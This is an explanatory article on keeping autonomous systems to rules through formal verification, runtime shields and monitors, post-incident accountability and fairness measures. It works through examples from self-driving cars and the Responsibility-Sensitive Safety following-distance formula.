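# Combining formal verification, runtime enforcement and accountability in autonomous systems

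## Verification, enforcement and accountability explained

An autonomous decision system is software, or a machine run by software, that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and programs that screen job applicants or approve loans.

People who build or regulate autonomous systems can hold them to rules in three ways. With formal verification, they prove before a system is used that it will obey the rules. With runtime enforcement, they attach a component that corrects the system's actions while it runs. They can also reconstruct what happened after something has gone wrong. This supports accountability, which is the ability to establish what a system did, whether it broke a rule, and who must answer for it.

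One collision can illustrate what each method does. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated self-driving car at an intersection where another car has the right of way. The software registers the other car's right-turn signal as on. The self-driving car enters the intersection, the other car goes straight, and they collide. The self-driving car was plainly in the wrong because it did not have the right of way, but it is harder to establish why it moved and what could have stopped it.

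### Proof before use

Formal verification requires a written specification and a written model. The specification states precisely, usually in logic, what the system must or must not do. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it determines which traces are possible. A trace is the ordered record of a system's states, inputs and actions in one run. For the car, a trace includes its position and speed at each tick of the clock, its sensor readings, and when it braked. Formal verification proves that every trace the model allows meets the specification. Wing (2021) writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, which means "in environment E, the model M satisfies property P". When the property fails, many tools return a counterexample, a trace that violates the property, and engineers use it to repair the design.

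In model checking, engineers typically describe the system as a machine with a finite number of states and write the requirement in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program then checks the requirement by exploring every state the machine can reach. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites work by Webster and colleagues, who checked the decision software of a pilotless aircraft against the British Rules of the Air that bind human pilots. The method is fairly easy to use because the search is automatic, but each added variable multiplies the number of states, and a detailed model of a busy intersection can have too many for a computer to search.

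Theorem proving works by logical deduction, which a person and a program usually carry out together. One deduction can cover infinitely many states, so the method suits continuous quantities such as speed and distance. Luckcuck gives the example of a ground rover, which Mitsch and colleagues proved will not run into fixed or moving obstacles. Their software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. The other steps take expertise, and the finished proof is hard to explain to anyone without mathematical training.

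With either method, the proof holds only for the model. Suppose engineers assume that a car signalling right will turn right. Entering the intersection is then safe in the model, and they can prove that the vehicle will never collide, but it can still crash if a real car signals right and doesn't turn. Cano Córdoba (2025) warns in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on safety, fairness and accountability, that "the guarantees are only as good as the model". Luckcuck calls the mismatch between design-time models and the world the reality gap.

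A stricter specification, "never enter without the right of way", would have exposed the fault before the crash. But human drivers often go ahead when another driver signals them to, and someone has to decide whether the car may do the same. Judson and colleagues say that proof before use often fails in practice partly because specifications raise questions of law and policy, like this one, on which people disagree. They add that no algorithm can determine whether any given program is correct, and that even a feasible proof may require more computing than anyone will pay for.

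### Monitoring and enforcement during the run

Runtime monitoring checks a running system against a specification without changing what the system does. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts it with model checking, which covers all possible executions in advance. A monitor follows only the current execution, and can do so even without a reliable model. Because it has only the trace so far, its verdict can be satisfied, violated, or still undecided.

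The possible verdicts depend on the rule. A safety property, such as "never collide", is a requirement whose violation shows at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the car eventually crosses". No finite trace can refute it, because a car that has waited for an hour may still cross in the next minute. Specifications usually need both kinds, since a car could avoid driving into anyone by never moving. A deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because "cross within two minutes" is violated if the car has not crossed when the time is up. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) rebuild the distinction from the finite stretches of behaviour that an observer can see. They give a new proof of Alpern and Schneider's classic theorem that every property of traces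 is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. They confirmed all their proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics line by line.

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof hold. Luckcuck reports a design in which engineers use a model checker to show that a vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others. On the road, a monitor compares the traffic with the model, and if another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the car goes into a safe stop. This narrows the reality gap, but only for the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

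Runtime enforcement goes further than monitoring by blocking or replacing actions while the system runs, so that the specification holds. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Its faulty controller accelerates too readily and, without enforcement, breaks the limit. The enforcer holds back an early acceleration command for 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 metres, and suppresses a later one at a gap of 79 metres. Between the controller's commands it inserts two of its own, one after about five seconds to hold the speed and one after about eleven to slow down. With these changes, the car keeps the required distance throughout.

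A shield is an enforcement component that restricts or overrides a decision maker's choices. Engineers compute it from a model and a specification. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the decision maker's proposed choice, and returns the choice that the system will execute. The function doesn't depend on how the decision maker arrived at its proposal, so the same shield can be used with a hand-written planner or a neural network. Some shields instead give the decision maker a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Interference measures how often a shield changes the original decision, or the penalty for doing so.

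Many shields use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. For example, in one state our car is waiting while a signalling car approaches. Suppose, for illustration, that one signalling driver in twenty goes straight on. The action "enter" then leads to a collision with probability 0.05 and a clear crossing with probability 0.95, while "wait" carries no risk. A shield for absolute safety blocks "enter" because a collision is possible. A shield with a tolerance of 0.1 can allow it. Shields have such tolerances because absolute safety is often impossible, or possible only if the car hardly moves.

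Enforcement has the same weakness as proof, because a shield guarantees safety only within the model it assumes. If engineers had computed the shield on the assumption that signalling cars turn, it would have let the car into the intersection. A shield also needs a specification, so it cannot enforce duties that nobody has managed to state precisely. Even a shield that works perfectly does not settle who is answerable. If it brakes hard and the driver behind runs into the car, the maker of the driving software, the maker of the shield and the operator may each blame one of the others.

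### Investigation after harm

An audit record is a stored account of actions, context and approvals from which someone can check compliance later. Crash investigators depend on such records. Judson and colleagues translate a car's logs and the code of its decision program into logic, so that an investigator can pose counterfactual queries, which are questions about what the system would or might have done had the facts differed. The answer to a "might" query is yes if the car does the thing in at least one of the situations the investigator describes; for a "would" query, it must do so in all of them. For example, an investigator can ask whether a different turn signal might have led the car to stay where it was. A yes is consistent with the car having relied on the signal, and a no with it going regardless. The difference matters because courts tend to treat recklessness more severely than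 an honest mistake.

One drawback of accountability is that it comes after the harm is done. Another is that these logs record only what the software registered, which may be wrong. If the other car never signalled and a camera misread a reflection, the log will still show a right-turn signal, and the investigator will need outside evidence to find the error. Counterfactual queries of this sort also require access to the code. Even a complete reconstruction has to be compared with a rule before anyone can call the conduct a breach, and law and policy must determine whether the manufacturer, the operator or someone else pays.

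The methods can support one another by sharing such a rule. Engineers can reuse the specification they wrote for a proof to build a shield, and investigators can judge the system's behaviour against it. An investigation can also expose a false assumption, such as the one about turn signals, which engineers then correct in the model before they repeat the proof and recompute the shield. Luckcuck compares the arrangement to a driving licence. Engineers would check the software against the formalised requirements of the driving test before it goes on the road, monitors would keep checking it against the same requirements in traffic, and a car that no longer met them could lose its licence.

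### Safety, fairness and accountability as requirements

All of this presupposes agreement on what to demand of a system. For example, the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, list seven requirements. Three are relevant here: technical robustness and safety; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; and accountability. (The other four are human oversight, privacy, transparency, and the well-being of society and the environment.) Wing's review presents the same three as questions: whether the system does no harm, whether its outcomes are unbiased, and who or what is responsible for them.

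Safety in this everyday sense is broader than the technical term "safety property". "Do no harm" becomes a safety property only after someone decides which harms count and how to detect them.

Fairness has several competing definitions. Group fairness is a requirement that outcomes or error rates be similar across groups of people, and its simplest measure is demographic parity, which compares rates of favourable decisions. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a company that has seen six applicants, three from group A and three from group B, and has offered jobs to one from A and two from B:

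offer rate in A = 1/3, offer rate in B = 2/3, gap = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Exact demographic parity would require a gap of zero.

Equal opportunity, another group measure, compares groups using only the people who merited a favourable decision. Suppose one applicant in A and two in B were qualified, and the company hired exactly those three. The hiring rate among the qualified is 1/1 in A and 2/2 in B, so the gap is zero. These six decisions satisfy equal opportunity even though they fail demographic parity. The calculation requires knowing who was qualified, which a company may never find out about the people it turned away.

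Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, regardless of group rates. It can conflict with the group measures. For example, the company could reach demographic parity by making an offer to one more applicant from A, but if that applicant's record matches that of the rejected applicant from B, the company would be treating two similar people differently.

Six decisions are too few to establish bias, as Cano Córdoba points out, but the same rates after 1,000 applicants would be stronger evidence. A workable specification therefore sets a number of decisions T and a threshold κ, and requires the gap between groups' rates to be at most κ after T decisions. This makes fairness a safety property in the technical sense, because any violation is detectable at decision T, and a shield can enforce it. Parity "in the long run" is not a safety property, because no finite series of decisions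 can refute it.

Accountability is hard to verify formally. The European guidelines explain it in terms of responsibility, auditability and accessible redress, much of which lies outside the software. Engineers can prove that a program logs every action, but not who owes compensation. Wing makes the general point that verification is limited to the requirements people can formalise.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

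Research on these methods, alone and in combination, relies on very different kinds of evidence. A proof shows that a property holds in every case a model allows, but not that the model matches a real road or hiring office. Simulations come closer to real conditions and can show whether a shield still prevents collisions when a vehicle has realistic brakes and delayed sensors, but programmers still decide how the simulated traffic behaves. With data on past decisions, such as loan or hiring records, researchers can measure how many outcomes a fairness rule would change and how much it would reduce accuracy, though the records may reflect the prejudices of the people who made the decisions.

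Reconstructing a single decision from a program's code and logs can show why the program acted as it did, but not how common such decisions are. Prototypes show that rules, enforcement and records can work together in one piece of software, on tasks its builders chose. Only real crashes show actual harm and how companies, investigators and courts respond to it, but the evidence is limited to whatever records survive. Studies that ask people to judge accidents described by researchers measure whom the public holds responsible, but they cannot establish whom the law should hold responsible.

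## Proofs about what a shield can guarantee

A proof about a shield usually shows that the system obeys a rule whatever the decision maker proposes and whatever the environment does within the model. Whether such a proof is possible depends first on the rule, because some rules can't be enforced by watching a system and intervening.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors, such as firewalls and operating system access controls, that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor follows a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it must halt a run that is in breach even if a later action would repair the breach, because the program might end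 before that action. It also has to halt a forbidden run after finitely many steps, so every breach must be detectable by then. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

The first condition excludes some important rules. Schneider's example is a ban on information leaks. Whether one variable reveals another depends on the values both would have taken in other runs, so nobody can tell from a single run whether the ban was broken. The rule "an applicant's sex must not affect the decision" has the same form. Checking it requires comparing the actual decision with the one the program would have made about an otherwise identical applicant of a different sex, so a monitor that follows only the actual decisions cannot enforce it.

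Halting is also a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert actions of their own. If a log entry must follow every payment, for example, a halting monitor would have to stop every payment, because each one breaks the rule until its entry is written. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the program writes the entry and then release both, so no payment takes effect without an entry.

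*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, extended the theory to programs that never end. It required a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it preserves the effect of runs that already obey the rule. Edit automata can meet both requirements for "infinite renewal" properties, under which an endless run is legal exactly when it keeps returning to a legal point. The payment rule is one of these, since the run becomes legal again each time the log catches up. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

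Holding actions back works for payments, but a moving car needs some command at every moment. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) makes this point about reactive systems generally, and says that researchers introduced shields to enforce rules without delaying or skipping steps. It also describes enforcement monitors as limited to safety properties. This contradicts the result on edit automata if applied to all monitors, but it is fair for those that must respond to each action immediately.

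There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is halted. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this limit into the theory by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. One of its rules forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins until enough clock ticks have passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor cannot enforce this one, because the breach occurs at a clock tick, which it cannot prevent. The safety property "cross within two minutes" has the same problem, because a halted car will miss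 the deadline.

Basin and colleagues proved that if a finite-state machine can express a rule, an algorithm can decide whether the rule is enforceable in this sense and, if it is, construct the monitor. They also proved that no algorithm can decide this for every rule in the richer class of context-free languages. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaced the two classes of events with a lattice that orders actions by how much control the monitor has over them.

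### Computing a shield as a game

To compute a shield, engineers treat the system and its environment as the two players in a safety game. The system picks an action, the environment picks any response the model allows, and the system loses if play reaches an unsafe state. The environment stands for everything the shield can observe but not prevent, such as other drivers or a slippery road. Because the environment may always make the worst move, a winning strategy is safe against every response in the model.

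The winning region is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. To find it, a program starts with all the safe states. It deletes each state in which every available action could lead to an unsafe or already deleted state, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. In each remaining state, the most permissive winning strategy allows every action that can lead only to states in the region. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game is proportional to the number of states.

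For example, suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is standing and may stay indefinitely. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the software can brake (lower the speed by one), hold (keep it the same) or accelerate (raise it by one). The car then moves forward by its new speed. The road is wet, so the environment may make a moving car slide one cell further. The car crashes if it moves more cells than are free in front of it.

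On the first pass, the program deletes the states in which even braking could cause an immediate crash. Braking from speed 3 gives speed 2, but if the car slides it covers three cells, so the program deletes the states at speed 3 with fewer than three free cells. For the same reason, it deletes the states at speed 2 with fewer than two. On the second pass, it deletes the states at speed 3 with three or four free cells, because braking and sliding could leave the car at speed 2 with zero or one free cells, and the first pass deleted those states. The third pass deletes nothing. The winning region therefore contains every state at speed 0 or 1, the states at speed 2 with at least two free cells, and the states at speed 3 with at least five.

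The shield can now test any command by the speed that would result:

| Speed after the command | Cells covered in this step, at worst | Cells then needed to stop | Free cells required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

At speed 2 with six free cells, the car may brake or hold, but not accelerate. With five cells, it may still hold. In the worst case it then slides, which leaves it at speed 2 with two cells. The shield now permits only braking. If the car slides again, it uses up both cells, and one more braking command stops it at the edge of the crossing.

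A car at speed 3 with four free cells ahead will stop in time if it brakes and doesn't slide. The shield still keeps it out of that state, because its safety would depend on it not sliding. Cano Córdoba points out that an earlier definition of a minimally interfering shield would have allowed runs in which the car enters this state and stops in time, since nothing unsafe happens in them.

### When observations arrive late

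The calculation so far assumes that the shield has the car's current position, but sensor readings take time to collect, process and transmit. Suppose that readings arrive one step late. The latest reading gives speed 2 and seven free cells, and the software's last command was to hold. The car's speed must still be 2, but it now has five free cells if it didn't slide and four if it did. Braking is safe in both cases, but holding is safe only with five free cells. A delay-resilient shield allows only the actions that are safe in every state the car could be in, so here it requires braking. The safety guarantee still applies, but the intervention is unnecessary if the car didn't slide, because a shield with current readings would have let it hold.

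The algorithm that Cano Córdoba and his co-authors adapted from work by Chen and colleagues generalises this step. It first solves the game without delay, then uses that solution to solve it with a delay of one step, and so on up to the largest delay the engineers expect. For each combination of an old reading and a stored list of recent commands, it works out which states are possible and keeps only the actions that are safe in all of them.

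Storing the commands matters a great deal. Without the last command in the example, the shield would have to allow for several current speeds as well as several positions. Cano Córdoba proves a general limit. With a delay of δ steps and a record of the last μ commands, a state can have a safe strategy only if the shortest path out of the winning region takes at least

δ − μ + 1

steps. With a delay of three steps and no record, danger must be at least four steps away. With all three commands on record, the bound falls to one step, which every state in the winning region satisfies.

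A full record still doesn't guarantee that a safe action exists. In the crossing example, braking is safe in every winning state, so the lists of safe actions always overlap. Now suppose a cyclist may have moved to the left or right of the car, and the car must swerve to the other side. If the reading arrives too late to tell which way the cyclist went, each swerve is safe in one case and causes a crash in the other, so no action is safe in both. The delay matters only because the environment can respond in more than one way. If it had only one possible response in each state, a shield with a full record could calculate the current state exactly.

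### Masking actions and replacing them

A pre-shield lists the permitted actions before the decision maker chooses, so it requires a decision maker that can accept a restricted list. A post-shield replaces unsafe choices after they are made, so it works even with a decision maker that can't be modified.

Either kind can protect software that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that the guarantee holds both during and after learning. This is useful because, without a shield, such software finds out that an action is dangerous by trying it.

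A post-shield also needs a way to choose the replacement action, because the most permissive strategy may leave several safe actions. Cano Córdoba proposes two scores for the states that could follow. Robustness is the smallest number of steps in which the system could leave the winning region. Controllability is the longest observation delay under which a safe strategy still exists from that state. The shield picks the safe action with the best average score over the states that might result, counting all paths to them as equally likely.

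If the car is at speed 2 with six free cells and the software tries to accelerate, the shield can make it hold its speed or brake instead. After holding, the car is at speed 2 with four or three free cells. In either case a single acceleration could take it out of the winning region, so the average robustness is 1. After braking, it is at speed 1 with five or four free cells. With four, one acceleration and a slide are enough to leave the region, but with five it takes two steps, so the average is 1.5. A shield that maximises robustness therefore brakes. Controllability gives no reason to prefer either action, because from all four states repeated braking keeps the car safe however late the readings arrive.

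The two scores agreed for most states in Cano Córdoba's experiments, but he proves that they can differ by any amount in either direction. A state many steps from danger can have no safe strategy under a short delay, because the environment can lead the system into a choice like the one about the cyclist. If the environment is fully predictable, a state can tolerate any delay even when it is one step from danger. Distance from danger is therefore only a rule of thumb for safety under delay. It takes less computation, though, because one search through the states gives every robustness score, while controllability requires solving the game for each delay.

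### What it means for a shield to be correct

Shields for games, Markov decision processes and hiring decisions were first defined separately. Cano Córdoba's reactive decision-making framework covers all of them with two functions. The environment function takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next observation. The decision maker's function takes the same history and the newest observation, and gives a probability for each action.

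In a safety game, it matters only whether an outcome's probability is zero, because an opponent may choose any possible outcome. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. In a classification problem, such as screening job applicants, each observation is usually a new applicant drawn from the same population regardless of earlier decisions, and the actions are labels such as "accept" and "reject". The framework can also represent cases where earlier decisions change who applies later.

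In this framework, a rule is a set of permitted traces. A shield is correct if every decision maker, once shielded, produces only permitted traces. A situation is a history together with a new observation. The shield's interference set for a particular decision maker contains every situation in which that decision maker might choose an action that the shield forbids or replaces.

It is easy to make a shield correct, or to keep it from interfering, if the other goal is ignored. A shield could always execute a safe controller's commands, which would be correct but useless because it would ignore the decision maker. A shield that lets everything through never interferes but provides no protection. Cano Córdoba calls a shield minimally correct if it is correct and, for every decision maker, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield.

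In a safety game that the system can win, the most permissive winning strategy produces a minimally correct shield. If another shield allowed an action that this one blocks, that action could lead out of the winning region, to a state from which no strategy guarantees safety. Some decision maker would choose that action, so the other shield would not be correct. Cano Córdoba also proves that a minimally correct shield never interferes with a decision maker that already obeys the rule against every response in the model. A driver who knows that the road has dried out could safely hold at speed 2 with four free cells, but the shield would still force the car to brake, because its model includes the slide.

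Some rules, such as the liveness property "the car eventually crosses", have no minimally correct shield. If the software keeps waiting, a correct shield must force the car across at some point. But whichever moment the designer picks, some other software would have sent the car across one step later, and the shield would have interfered needlessly. Waiting longer always reduces this needless interference, so no shield achieves the minimum.

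The definition also treats every interference as equally bad, which is a poor fit when some corrections are much worse than others. Fairness shields for decisions such as hiring instead minimise the total cost of corrections.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A safety game accounts for every possible response, however unlikely. Probabilistic shields instead use a Markov decision process and intervene only when the risk passes a threshold, tolerating some risk so that the car can keep moving.

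For each action, the shield computes the highest achievable probability of avoiding unsafe states after taking it, on the assumption that all later actions are as safe as possible. It can do this for an unlimited future or for a fixed number of steps. Write p(s, a) for that probability when the system takes action a in state s, and p(s) for the value under the best action. Cano Córdoba's shield allows the action if

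p(s, a) ≥ λ · p(s),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 allows only the safest actions, and a λ of 0 allows everything.

This threshold is relative. Other researchers use an absolute one, p(s, a) ≥ λ, which is stricter in dangerous states. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the best action in some state avoids harm with probability 0.75. The absolute rule allows only actions that avoid harm with probability at least 0.6, while the relative rule lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The relative rule therefore becomes more lenient as the state gets more dangerous. The drawback of the absolute rule is that in some states no action reaches the threshold, so the shield has to fall back on the safest one available.

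Both rules judge one decision at a time, so small risks can add up. Suppose a car returns to the same intersection after every clear crossing, each entry carries a 0.05 risk of collision, and the car could instead park permanently with no risk. With λ at 0.9, the relative rule allows the car to enter every time, because 0.95 ≥ 0.9 × 1. The probability of avoiding a collision over 20 entries is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the car never parks, it will eventually crash with probability 1.

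Cano Córdoba uses an example of this form to prove that a shielded system's overall probability of staying safe can be arbitrarily small, even with λ close to 1. This happens because of the assumption that later actions will be as safe as possible, which the shield does not enforce. He suggests requiring the overall probability of safety to exceed λ, but that would need a new definition of correctness. The proposed requirement fails the first of Schneider's conditions because it depends on the probabilities of all the runs together, so no single trace can show whether the system meets it.

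A manufacturer that advertises a shield with a 90% threshold has thus promised much less than a 90% chance of a safe journey. A shield built from a safety game guarantees that no run in the model is unsafe. This guarantee is stronger and easier to interpret, but the shield interferes more.

### Checking the model during the run

All these theorems are about a model of the real world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that its shields enforce the rule in every environment that fits the engineers' abstraction. The shield only has to work where the abstraction holds, so when the algorithm solves the game, it counts situations in which the environment has already broken the abstraction as wins for the system. Cano Córdoba says a basic limitation of his delay-resilient shields is that their behaviour is undefined once the real world departs from the game.

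Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014 to detect such departures. It starts from a model that combines a controller's decisions with differential equations for the physical motion, and from a proof that the model is safe. ModelPlex converts the model into an arithmetic formula that tests whether the model permits the transition from one measured state to the next. The formula contains only the old and new measurements and some constants. A theorem prover checks each step of the conversion, so the formula comes with a proof that it matches the model. The vehicle's computer evaluates the formula on every control cycle.

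For the car at the crossing, the formula would be true when the speed has changed by at most one and the car, if moving, has covered either as many cells as its new speed or one more. If the car brakes to speed 1 and covers three cells, the formula is false, and the monitor switches to a fallback such as an emergency stop.

Mitsch and Platzer proved that the current state is safe if the model is safe, the run began in a state that the proof allows, and the formula has been true at every step so far. This improves on the monitor that Luckcuck describes, which also compares traffic with a model, because engineers derive the check from the verified model by proof instead of writing it by hand and hoping that it covers every assumption.

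ModelPlex can derive two other checks. A controller monitor tests whether the verified controller could have given a command before the car executes it, so an unverified controller, such as a neural network, can drive as long as its commands pass. A prediction monitor tests whether the car would stay safe until the next cycle even if its motion departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

These checks answer part of the objection that proofs cover only models. Engineers no longer have to assume that the model is right throughout a journey, because the car tests it continually. But the test of the last transition can come too late. Suppose the car is at speed 2 with two free cells ahead. It brakes to speed 1, which should carry it two cells at most, but ice carries it three, and it crashes in the same step that the formula becomes false.

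The prediction monitor could have prevented this if the engineers had allowed for longer slides, but the maximum slide length is another assumption about the world. Allowing for slides of two cells raises the number of free cells required from five to seven at speed 2, and from nine to 12 at speed 3. A looser model triggers fewer alarms but makes the car more cautious all the time.

The theorem covers the run only as long as the formula stays true. When a check fails, an emergency stop may be the sensible fallback, but any proof that it works relies on a model of the brakes and the road, and the failed check is evidence that some part of that model is wrong.

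### Perception, specifications and size

ModelPlex also depends on the sensors. If a camera fails to detect the pedestrian and reports an empty crossing at every step, the readings agree with each other and with a model of an empty crossing, so the check passes and a shield computed for both cases will treat the crossing as empty. Engineers can handle a bounded error, such as a position that may be off by half a metre, as they handle a delay, by allowing only actions that are safe for every position within the bound. A missed pedestrian is not a bounded error, and to guard against one the shield would have to assume that any crossing might have someone on it.

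A shield can enforce its specification perfectly and still allow harm if the specification is wrong. Schneider illustrates this with the rule "send no messages after reading a file". A monitor enforces it only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can transmit data, and some of those may be hidden deep in the system. One of Cano Córdoba's car models has a similar gap. It defines a state as unsafe if the car is travelling faster than 2 metres per second, is within 5 metres of a pedestrian, and is further from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. The model therefore doesn't classify hitting a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second as unsafe. The definition may be reasonable for a test of braking, but a proof that the shield prevents these unsafe states does not establish that the car never hits anyone.

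The number of states limits how much detail a model can contain. Cano Córdoba's model of two cars approaching an intersection records each car's distance in steps of 2 metres up to 100, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second up to 20. That gives 51 distances and 21 speeds per car, or about 1.15 million combinations for two cars. A third car modelled the same way would multiply this by 1,071, to about 1.2 billion. Delay adds further computation, because the algorithm has to consider every possible list of recent commands. With three possible commands, each extra command in the list triples the number of lists. Computing the shield for the two cars took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

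Coarser models are smaller but less accurate. Cano Córdoba compensated by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. Even so, rounding sometimes put his simulated cars in states for which the shield had no strategy, although no violation followed.

Another way to save states is to compute a separate small shield for each pedestrian and allow only the actions that all the shields permit. Schneider's halting monitors can always be combined this way, because halting the program satisfies all of them. But a moving car may have no action that every shield permits. One pedestrian's shield might permit only braking while another's permits only accelerating, even though each shield is correct by itself. Cano Córdoba never encountered this case in his parking-lot simulations, where hard braking at low speed was typically safe, but he has no proof that rules it out.

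## Driving rules that define safe behaviour and fault together

A shield's guarantee holds only while other road users behave as its model allows. If the model allows everything they could physically do, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has no safe action, because the drivers on either side could swerve into it at any moment. But the guarantee covers too little if the model allows only considerate driving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses the legal duty to take reasonable care to decide which behaviour the model should allow. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed RSS and started from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, wait for others to give you the right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid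 a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

They then turned these rules into formulas. Engineers can use the formulas to prove that cars obeying the rules never collide, a runtime component can use them to brake when a car is about to violate a rule, and investigators can use them to decide which car was at fault.

The Mobileye researchers favoured proof because test driving takes too long. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

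### The minimum following distance

The simplest formula covers one car following another. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as RSS assumes it ever will. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may accelerate during that moment, and then brakes. The gap is safe if the rear car stops before reaching the front one.

Write v for the rear car's speed and w for the front car's. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during it. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at B at most. The minimum safe distance is

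d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The first term is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds, 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. The second is the extra distance if it accelerates during that time, ½ × 3 × 0.5², or about 0.4 metres. By then the rear car is travelling at 21.5 m/s. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so the third term is 21.5²/8, or about 57.8 metres. The formula subtracts the fourth term, the front car's stopping distance of 20²/16 = 25 metres, because the front car also moves forward as it brakes. The minimum gap is therefore about 43 metres.

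If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 28.9 metres and the minimum gap to about 14 metres. Other choices also make a large difference:

| Response time | Rear car's acceleration | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
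| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 68.2 m |

The values in the third row come from a calibration study by Xu and colleagues, which Hasuo (2022) uses as an example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The last row assumes the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a high limit on the front car's braking makes the guarantee hold in more real situations, but that traffic could not flow normally with no limit.

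The formula compares the cars' positions only at the start and when the rear car stops. Hasuo stresses that this is enough only because the rear car's assumed braking is weaker than the front car's. It is also enough when the rates are equal, as in the second row. If the rear car braked at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula would give a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car would gain about 2.4 metres on the front car before their speeds matched, so a gap of 2 metres would end in a crash.

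### Dangerous situations and responsibility

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. The minimum safe sideways distance is calculated much like the one along the road. It must leave a small margin between the cars after both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways.

Once a situation is dangerous, each car must make the RSS "proper response", which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. A car that gets too close from behind may drive freely within its acceleration limit during the response time. It must then brake at least at the minimum rate until the gap is safe again. The front car may continue as long as it doesn't brake harder than its own limit.

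When a car cuts in from the next lane, the gap along the road is already too short, and the sideways distance then becomes unsafe too. Both cars must stop moving sideways towards each other. The car that has kept to its lane isn't moving sideways, so in practice the duty falls on the car cutting in.

A car is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. Right of way changes what that response is, but it does not excuse driving into someone. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is room to stop. If a car can't tell which route another will take, it must respond properly for every possible route. The self-driving car in Judson and colleagues' simulated collision relied on a turn signal alone, which this rule would not have allowed.

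A car also has a duty to compensate for other people's mistakes. If another car fails to respond properly, the first car must swerve or brake harder if that would prevent a collision and wouldn't breach its duties to anyone else.

The braking values determine fault as well as the safe distance, so the same collision can be judged differently under different values. Suppose a car has followed another for a minute at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres. The front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly. The rear car has no room to swerve, so it brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second and hits the front car at about 9 m/s. If the rules set the rear car's minimum braking at 4 m/s², the safe gap was 43 metres. The situation had then been dangerous for a minute, and the rear car is responsible because it did not brake to restore the gap. If the rules set the minimum at 8 m/s², the safe gap was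 14 metres, and the rear car is not responsible because it was following lawfully and made the proper response as soon as danger arose.

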